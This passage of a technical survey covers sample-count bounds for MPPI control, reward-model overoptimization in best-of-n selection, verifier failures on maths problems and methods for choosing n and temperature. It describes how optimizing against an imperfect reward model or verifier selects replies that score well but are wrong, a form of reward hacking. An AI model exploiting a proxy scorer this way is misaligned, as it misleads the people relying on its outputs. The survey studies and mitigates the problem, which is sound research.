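where C is the highest cost any allowed plan can have. The square root contains the usual 1/√K. The exponential shows what a low temperature may cost. To keep the bound constant, K has to grow in proportion to exp(C²/λ²). With C = 1, moving from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 multiplies the required samples by about 20, and moving on to λ = 0.25 multiplies them by a further 160,000. These are worst-case figures. A sharper version of the bound replaces the exponential with a measure of how far q* is from the sampling distribution, which is the square root of the last column in the ten-command table.

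Lei and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated four-jointed arm reaching through a narrow passage, where each plan had five steps of four torques. With 5,000 samples, lowering λ generally increased the Monte Carlo error. With λ fixed at 7, the error fell at about the predicted rate of 1/√K as the number of samples K rose from 500 to 50,000. Sampling around a good plan found offline gave smaller errors than sampling around zero torque. The evidence is weakest at the lowest temperatures, because the infinite-sample answer used as the reference was estimated from 400,000 samples, and such estimates become unreliable when λ is very small.

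Their guarantee for the closed loop is weaker than the word "stability" suggests. For any bounded set of starting states, the system reaches a small neighbourhood of its target in finite time, with probability as close to 1 as the user likes, if the horizon is long enough, λ is low enough and there are enough samples for that λ. The system isn't guaranteed to stay there, because MPPI draws new random samples at every step and an occasional bad batch is bound to turn up over an unlimited run.

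### Finding the best of several valleys

When the cost has more than one valley, the controller can also settle in the wrong one. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, study repeated MPPI updates on one fixed cost function, with the machine held still between updates. They assume a single best plan that is clearly better than any plan away from it. They prove that for any starting distance there is a temperature below which the updates, with unlimited samples, converge to one point at a steady rate. That point approaches the best plan as λ goes to zero.

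Their example is a curve with its global minimum at 0 and a higher local minimum at 3. When the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, updates that start at 4 settle near 3 at every temperature tried, down to λ = 1/8. With a standard deviation of 1, they get close to 0. The theorem guarantees that updates with the narrower noise also get close to 0 at some lower temperature, but only with unlimited samples.

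With a finite number of samples, the sufficient count under slightly stronger assumptions is

K ≥ (12J/δ) · (1 + Bσ²/λ)^(d/2) · exp(r²/(2σ²)),

where J is the number of updates, d the number of commands in the whole plan, B a limit on the curvature near the best plan, and r the greatest distance from it at which the updates may start. For a starting distance of 4, the last factor is about 3,000 with noise of standard deviation 1. With 0.35 it is about 10²⁸. Wider noise can therefore do more for a badly placed plan than a lower temperature.

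The middle factor depends on the permitted final error ε. To guarantee that error, λ has to shrink in proportion to ε²/d, and the sample count then grows like 1/εᵈ. For a plan of 20 numbers (d = 20), like the four-jointed arm's, halving ε multiplies the count in the bound by 2²⁰, about a million. In the linear-quadratic case, d is the number of commands per step times the number of steps, so a longer horizon raises the exponent.

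### Can a user work out the sample count beforehand?

Some bounds look much kinder. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, reports that in certain cases the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of control inputs, while the cost of exact dynamic programming, which tabulates the best action for every state, grows exponentially. Yoon and Kim's formula for linear systems has the same feature. To keep the Monte Carlo error below ε with probability 1 − η, it is enough to take

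K ≥ C₁² · log(4m/η) / ε²,

where C₁ is a constant for the system. At η = 0.05, going from 1 input to 100 roughly doubles the count if C₁ stays the same.

The condition on C₁ matters because the logarithm accounts only for getting all m inputs right at once. C₁ contains everything else that makes a problem hard, including the average weight of a random plan, which can be tiny when plans are long or λ is low. Yoon and Kim note that C₁ generally depends on the horizon. Their formula also guarantees closeness to the unlimited-sample command, which still has its temperature bias, whereas Fiedler and Borghi bound closeness to the true optimum. The logarithmic bound is therefore consistent with the exponential one.

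Honda considers it an open problem to estimate in advance how many samples a general problem needs. The number depends on the temperature, the width of the noise and the shape of the cost function, which interact. The bounds from Lei and colleagues and from Fiedler and Borghi apply to far more general cost functions than earlier ones, but using them requires quantities that a user seldom knows, such as the cost gap around a best plan that the controller hasn't found yet. Fiedler and Borghi say they don't claim these constants are easy to find.

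### The cost that matters

All these results compare MPPI with the plan that minimises the cost function it was given, using a model that predicts correctly. Yoon and Kim allow random disturbances, but the controller knows the system's equations exactly, and Lei and colleagues leave errors in the model to future work. The theorems hold whether or not the cost function is the right one. If the car's cost function leaves out the cyclist, more samples with a well-chosen λ still bring the car closer to the lowest-cost path under that function, however near the cyclist it runs.

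## Best-of-n against a learned reward model: the 2022 overoptimization experiment

More samples help a controller whose model and cost function are right, but the scorer in best-of-n is usually a learned reward model that makes mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that as n grows, the true reward rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score from the learned model keeps rising. Their experiments at OpenAI used language models of the GPT-3 generation, which are small by today's standards, but later experiments still copy the design.

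### A reward model in place of human judges

Human judgements are expensive, and fitting a curve to small differences in quality takes a great many of them. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model stand in for the people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project on training language models to follow instructions, and defined its score as the true reward. They called it the "gold" reward model. The experiment then had four steps:

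1. A base policy wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions. In most of the experiments it had 1.2 billion parameters.
2. The gold model scored both replies in each pair, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10,000 for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
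4. They ran best-of-n with each proxy as the scorer and used the gold model to score the winners.

They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

Running best-of-n separately for every n would waste most of the generated text, so the researchers estimated the results for every n from one large batch. Their method sorts the batch by proxy score and calculates how often each reply would score highest among n replies picked at random. For n = 2, a batch of four has six possible pairs. The top reply wins three of them, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. The average of their gold scores, weighted 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, is the estimated gold reward of best-of-2.

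### The fitted law and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected policy and the base policy, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. α is the slope of the curve at the start, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off.

The square root can be justified by assuming that the replies' true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting the mean up by m then gives a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) nats, so the gain at a given KL is σ√(2·KL), which is proportional to d. Selection by a perfect scorer would give a nearly straight line in d, and β measures how far the real curve bends below it.

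The slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum. Putting it back into the formula gives a peak gain of α²/(4β), at a divergence of α²/(4β²) nats. The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

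An invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25 shows the shape.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples provide 90% of the maximum gain here. Increasing the number of samples from 147 to 1,000 multiplies the computation by nearly seven and reduces the gain by 5%. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, and beyond that the selected replies are worse on average than a single unselected reply.

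### The test at 60,000 samples

Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several against their data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence comes from testing it at larger n. They settled on the formula when their largest n was 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats) and report that the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. The proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, but a straight line didn't extrapolate well, and the researchers leave the exact form open.

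The law describes an average over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" out of 10 candidates. Out of 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

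The gold model thus scored the pothole above the sponge, although few people would do the same. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They add that different reward models tend to give correlated scores, so a proxy may agree with a gold reward model more closely than it would with people.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

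With the base policy and the number of comparisons fixed, α and β change smoothly as the proxy grows, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. β gets smaller, so a larger proxy allows more selection before the true reward starts to fall. In the invented example, halving β to 0.125 doubles the peak gain to 2 and moves the peak from 4 nats to 16, which would take about 24 million samples to reach. With a good enough reward model, therefore, the decline in the formula may occur only at values of n too large to sample in practice.

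More training data also raises the gold reward and reduces overoptimization, though α and β follow no simple formula in the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Training four times over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged and lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training once on 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655, so the improvement came from the new comparisons and not just from more training steps.

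The size of the base policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its ordinary replies were already better. For both, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Since n fixes the divergence of best-of-n, the best n was also about the same. These results come from only two policy sizes.

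### Reinforcement learning spends far more KL

Gao and colleagues also trained the base policy against the same proxies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights in many small steps. The gold reward again rose and fell, but it followed a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then declines more gently. It can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

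Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and its KL is also much larger when the reward starts to fall. Each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, as each MPPI update starts from the previous plan. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in PPO and with the logarithm of n in best-of-n.

A KL limit that works for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to where to stop reinforcement learning. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the score a great deal. When gold reward was plotted against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

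Raising the KL penalty in the training objective only made training stop earlier on the same curve, so the gold reward at a given KL divergence didn't improve. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Collecting fresh human comparisons during training should help more. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the law for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The paper doesn't test the prediction.

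### Why random noise alone predicts no decline

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the mildest version, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise.

Let the true reward X be normal with mean 0 and variance σ², let the noise Z be normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and let the proxy score be S = X + Z. Define

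k = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The covariance of X with S is σ², and the variance of S is σ² + τ². The covariance of X − kS with S is therefore σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = 0. Because X and S are jointly normal, zero covariance means that X − kS is independent of S. Its mean is also zero, so the average true reward among replies with proxy score c is kc.

Best-of-n chooses by proxy score alone, so the winner's expected true reward is k times the expected highest proxy score among the n candidates. Since k is positive and the expected highest score rises with n, the expected true reward rises too, however large the noise is.

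With σ² = τ² = 1, half of the winner's proxy score is real:

| n | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true reward | True reward divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

The gap between the proxy score and the true reward widens with n, but the true reward never falls. The last column is nearly constant, so this kind of noise produces almost a straight line in d. It can explain why α is lower than it would be for a perfect scorer, but not β.

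Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Since they observed a decline, either the noise has a different distribution or something else causes the decline. They suspect what they call extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection finds replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation is an interpretation of the fitted curve, and the experiment doesn't test it directly. The shape of the error distribution's tails also matters, as results on maths problems show.

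### Replications with smaller open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with publicly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on high-end graphics processors.

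They reproduced the rise and fall, but the decline was hard to see until they deliberately flipped 25% of the training labels, which is roughly how often human annotators disagree. This may be because d is only about 2.9 at 12,500 samples, so under the fitted law with α = 1, the peak would be beyond the tested range for any β below about 0.17. An experiment that finds no decline up to some n shows only that the peak, if there is one, lies beyond that n.

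Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss resist overoptimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. Coste and colleagues later found evidence against using the loss to predict this resistance. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, and the proxy with the highest loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

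Differences between such proxies are also useful, because a reply that exploits one proxy's mistake may not score well on the other four. Coste and colleagues scored each reply by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, they saw no decline in best-of-n performance, even with noisy labels. Using the plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken proxy can raise the average.

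The peak can come much earlier when the reward model is poor. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai et al. (2024) trained Pythia proxies of about a billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons, and used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 9,600 as the gold standard. The average rank correlations between the proxies and the gold model were only 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. With limited training data, quality fell once n exceeded 32, which is only 2.5 nats. They also cite an earlier result from AlpacaFarm, a simulation of training with human feedback, in which 25% label noise made best-of-n worse beyond n = 16.

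### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiment uses much larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from Qwen3, a current open model family. They collected 1,000 prompts from real users, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 replies to each, and paired these to get up to 300,000 comparisons. Their law includes the number of comparisons M, which the 2022 law had left out:

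gain ∝ √min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence. It fits their measurements with an R² of 97% to 99%, for best-of-n and for the exponentially reweighted policy alike.

For small K this is the 2022 law without its β term. For large K the gain levels off because the comparison data cover a limited number of replies. In the theory behind the law, the true rewards of replies are independent and normally distributed, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M replies, and the best estimate of any other reply's reward is the mean. If a fraction p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, no selection rule can gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) over the base policy, however many samples it uses.

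The useful KL budget therefore grows like log M. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain from more comparisons is small, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 11%.

This law predicts a plateau where the 2022 law predicts a decline, and its good fit doesn't show which is right. Aouad and colleagues report that their form fits better than linear or square-root growth, but that comparison mainly tests how the gain depends on the amount of data. They also say that performance under a proxy is liable to "plateau or degrade" beyond some budget. Their theory treats replies as unrelated, whereas a real reward model generalises from the replies it was trained on to new ones, and can do so wrongly.

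*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found that accuracy on maths problems rose and then clearly declined as n increased for several scorers, including two small reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, released in 2025. For general assistant requests, the evidence of a decline still comes mainly from the older and smaller models. None of these experiments tested best-of-n against a large current reward model with people judging the results, so the largest safe n in that case has not been measured.

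## Choosing among answers to maths problems: why more samples can lower accuracy

Gao and colleagues showed that the true reward can fall as n grows, but their experiment didn't test why. The cause is easier to find with maths problems because each answer is either right or wrong, so the true reward is 1 or 0 and its average is the share of problems solved. The question is how a scorer that gives right answers higher scores on average can pick wrong answers more often as n grows.

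### A verifier for school maths

The reversal appeared in maths a year before the 2022 experiment. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each one, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then used these labels to train a second language model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

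At test time, the model generated 100 solutions to each new problem, and the one with the highest verifier score was returned. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model and verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that generated one solution per problem.

In "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and fell beyond that. The paper suggests that sampling more solutions eventually produces "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The verifier's training labels may also have contributed to the drop, because they marked a solution with faulty reasoning as correct if it reached the right number.

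Choosing the final answer by a vote among several solutions makes the result less dependent on one overrated solution. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results from a vote among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting is the closest a decoder comes to MPPI's weighted average, since written solutions can't be averaged but their final answers can be counted.

Majority voting fails when the right answer is not the most common one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH, a harder benchmark. With enough samples, 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer, but majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. Asking the model to choose among its own samples can be even less accurate. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models that did this scored 8 to 17 points below a majority vote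 in four test settings.

### A contest between two top scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the decline by giving right and wrong answers separate score distributions. If a model solves a problem with probability p, about np of its n answers are right and n(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest score among the right answers exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones.

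With two replies, the scorer affects the result only when one is right and the other wrong. Let q be the probability that the right one then scores higher. Accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q,

which is greater than p exactly when q is greater than one half. If both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μc (correct) and μw (wrong), this happens whenever μc is greater than μw.

At large n, the spread of the scores matters more than their mean. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The second term keeps growing with m, so the group of answers whose scores have the larger standard deviation eventually produces the highest score, even if its average is lower.

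| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If scores are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows when correct answers have the higher mean score (μc > μw) but wrong answers have the larger spread (σw > σc). If the spreads are equal, the selected answer almost always comes from the group with the higher mean once n is large.

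This fits with the earlier result that independent normal noise never makes the true reward fall, because that result assumed equally large noise for good and bad replies. Here the noise is larger for wrong answers, so accuracy can fall even with normal distributions.

### The crossover point

Yano and colleagues estimate where wrong answers catch up by setting the two approximate maxima equal:

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

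Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average. If the standard deviation of wrong answers is 0.2 larger than that of right answers, n* is about 270,000. If it is 0.3 larger, n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 260, and if it is 0.4 larger, n* is exp(1/0.32), or about 23. An error of 0.1 in measuring this difference can therefore change the estimate a thousandfold.

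The formula also leaves out p and uses an approximation that is poor for small samples, so n* isn't the best n. The exact accuracy is easy to compute for a given pair of distributions. Iyengar gives it as

n · p · (average of H(Y)ⁿ⁻¹ over the scores Y of right answers),

where H(y) is the probability that a random reply scores below y. The table uses p = 0.5, right answers with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, so n* is 260.

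| n | Accuracy of best-of-n | Chance that at least one reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 68% | 94% |
| 16 | 71% | 99.998% |
| 64 | 69% | nearly 100% |
| 260 | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 43% | nearly 100% |

Accuracy peaks at around 16 samples and is 7 points lower at n*. At n*, the highest-scoring wrong answer still scores slightly below the highest-scoring correct one on average, because √(2 log m) overstates the maximum of a small number of draws. For 130 draws from a standard normal distribution, the formula gives 3.1, but the average maximum is about 2.6. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, not the exact optimum, although the best n was close to it in their simulations with normal scores.

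The share of right answers at each score explains the shape of the curve. In this example, the share peaks at 73% among replies that score around 2.4 and is only 42% among those that score around 5. Raising n pushes the winning score up past 2.4 and towards 5. Iyengar proves that as n grows without limit, accuracy approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range.

### Perfect and imperfect checkers

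With a perfect checker, best-of-n fails only when all n replies are wrong. If each reply is independently correct with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially in n. At p = 0.3, the failure rate is 2.8% for 10 replies and 0.08% for 20.

An imperfect scorer is much slower, even when right answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread. For normal scores, Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate shrinks roughly like

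1 / n^((σc/σw)² − 1),

multiplied by factors that change more slowly. If σc is 1.2 times σw, the exponent is 0.44, so this term cuts failures by a factor of only 2.8 for every tenfold increase in samples. If the spreads are equal, the exponent is zero and the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of n.

These rates apply to a single problem. Averaged over a benchmark, accuracy rises slowly with more samples, even with a perfect checker, because some problems are nearly impossible for the model. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 27% of its attempts at MATH problems right. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

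A checker that only accepts or rejects answers, as unit tests do for code, behaves differently from a reward model. Let τ be the chance that it accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system returns a random accepted answer, Iyengar's formula for the accuracy is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), with a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

With p = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accuracy is 45% with one sample and 84% with four, and it levels off at 90%. It doesn't decline because extra samples don't change the proportion of accepted answers that are right. The method doesn't pick the highest-scoring answer, so drawing more samples doesn't make it more likely to pick a wrong answer with a high score.

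The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. With the same checker and p = 0.05, it is 32%, because wrong answers are so common that most accepted answers are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in maths reasoning when human experts re-checked answers that a verifier had passed. The more samples a problem had needed before an answer passed, the more often that answer was wrong. Language models acting as judges underestimated how often this happened.

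### Scores from real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested their explanation on a public collection of 10,000 replies per problem. It covers 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in maths and programming. They scored every reply with six open reward models, including four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing n replies from each pool.

The reported average scores and variances cover 18 cases, which combine six reward models with three pairings of a maths benchmark and a language model. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual problems met both conditions for an eventual decline in accuracy.

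Accuracy over all problems nevertheless kept rising. With the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. One reason is that the crossover can occur at a large n. Applying the formula to this reward model's average statistics, with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gives an n* of about 125 on GSM8K but about 25,000 on MATH.

Another reason is that a larger variance needn't mean a longer upper tail. On GSM8K, all six reward models gave wrong answers scores that were skewed towards low values, so much of the extra spread was among low-scoring answers, which best-of-n rarely picks. Yano and colleagues tested the fit for one case, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers to MATH problems, and found that skewed distributions generally matched the scores better than normal ones. In real data, σw > σc is a warning sign that accuracy may fall,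 but the outcome depends on how the highest scores are distributed.

### Stopping early without labels

A user who doesn't know which answers are right can't measure μc, μw, σc or σw directly. Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone, with a rule that runs while the model is still generating:

1. Draw at least 32 replies and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores for this problem.
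3. Treat the distribution with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
4. If the lower one has the larger spread, compute n* from the fitted values.
5. Stop if the number of replies drawn has reached n*, and return the one with the highest score. Otherwise draw more, up to the planned budget.

The table gives the results for the same Skywork model, both on all problems and on the cases where accuracy declined with n.

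| Planned n | All problems, no rule | All problems, with rule | Declining cases, no rule | Declining cases, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 36.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 1,024 | 37.9% | 37.5% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% |

At the largest budget, the rule used 28% fewer samples and lost almost no accuracy overall. In the cases where accuracy declined, it recovered only about a third of the loss. One reason may be that accuracy can drop well before n*, as in the worked example above. The 4.9% figure is uncertain, because draws of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 repeatedly include the same few top-scoring replies.

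Yano and colleagues also compared the rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method, using the same average number of samples. At 64 samples, three of the earlier versions scored 0.1 points higher than the new rule and the other two scored 0.4 points lower. At 1,024 samples, the new rule reached 33.9%, compared with 31.5% to 32.2% for the earlier versions that could use that many.

The weakest step is the assumption that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers. On about 11% of problems, wrong answers had the higher mean score. This usually does no harm, because the rule stops only when the lower-scoring group has the larger spread. But the rule can stop too soon on the 1.4% of problems where right answers have the lower mean and the larger spread, since accuracy there would recover with more samples. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 point before stopping reduces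 that share to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of problems where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

The scores may also not form two groups. If every reply to a problem is wrong, a two-part mixture will still divide them into a "right" and a "wrong" group. Yano and colleagues say more work is needed on scores that lack two clear peaks or are far from normally distributed. They also leave open-ended requests, which have no right answer, to future research.

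### Lowering the scores of atypical answers

Another approach keeps the full sample budget and corrects the scores. The method that Yu and colleagues call "caution" assumes that a reward model is least reliable on replies unlike those it normally sees. It lowers a reply's score according to how unusual the reply looks to the reward model:

1. Sample replies to training problems from the base policy. No one has to label them as right or wrong.
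2. Run each reply through the reward model and record the activations at one of its internal layers.
3. Train a small separate network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations from the text of the reply.
4. At test time, measure the predictor's squared error on each candidate and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score.
5. Return the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

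The predictor makes small errors on familiar kinds of replies and larger ones on unfamiliar kinds, so its error measures how unfamiliar a reply is. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same signal for the opposite purpose, to reward agents for exploring new situations.

Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base policy. Their reward model was trained on data from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations and human ratings. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside maths. The peak is the highest accuracy at any n from 1 to 512.

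| Benchmark | Scorer | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Novelty penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with caution | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Novelty penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
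| BigBench-Hard | Reward model with caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard | Novelty penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples by nearly 10 points, though accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak. The result wasn't very sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 (where 0 is the reward model alone and 1 the penalty alone) gave final accuracies of 80.2% and 81.0%.

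Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activations with about half the error of small ones but gave lower accuracy on the maths problems, probably because they also learned to reproduce the activations for unusual replies. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations gave at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512.

On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model, even though the penalty has no information about which answers are correct. The reward model's scores were misleading there. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The cautious method ranked it 996th and ranked first a short, correct solution that gave its answer in the requested format. Because the penalty favours replies that look like the base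 policy's usual ones, it could also reject a correct solution that takes an unusual route.

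## Setting the sample count and temperature when the reward model is imperfect

The best n and λ depend on where the reward model is wrong, so a user has to tune them against the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues study which setting maximizes the true reward and how to find it using replies whose true reward is known.

### The hacking threshold

Most selection methods have a parameter that controls how strongly they select, such as n in best-of-n. Increasing it raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the base policy. Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the parameter value beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising.

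They replace each proxy score with its percentile u, as in the earlier derivation of the KL divergence of best-of-n. If t(u) is the average true reward of replies at percentile u, the winner of best-of-n has an average true reward of

f(n) = ∫₀¹ t(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

In their toy example, t(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and has a maximum of 1. The best replies are at the 92nd percentile, and the reply with the very highest proxy score is worthless. The integral is then a constant times n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which gives these values:

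| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 or 13 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about the shape of such curves. If the true reward is bounded and a higher setting always shifts probability smoothly towards higher proxy scores, as it does in best-of-n, then the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The curve can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

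The theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for replies between the 10th and 50th percentiles of the proxy ranking and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.01 at n = 10, 0.70 at n = 2,600 and 0.002 at n = 60,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if the true reward has at most one peak or one dip along the proxy ranking. This is plausible for many reward models, but a user can't take it for granted.

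### Hedging with a temperature or a random n

A user who has already drawn too many candidates can still hedge by switching to soft best-of-n with a suitable λ. Lowering λ shifts weight from lower-scoring candidates in the batch to higher-scoring ones. Lowering λ helps as long as the average within-batch covariance between the true reward and the proxy percentile, computed under the selection weights, is positive. The best λ is therefore usually the one at which this average covariance reaches zero.

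In the toy example, best-of-1,000 averages 0.03, but soft best-of-1,000 averages about 0.67 if the scores are percentiles and λ is 0.074. Tuning λ prevents the loss from oversampling here, but plain best-of-12 does as well with 12 replies instead of 1,000.

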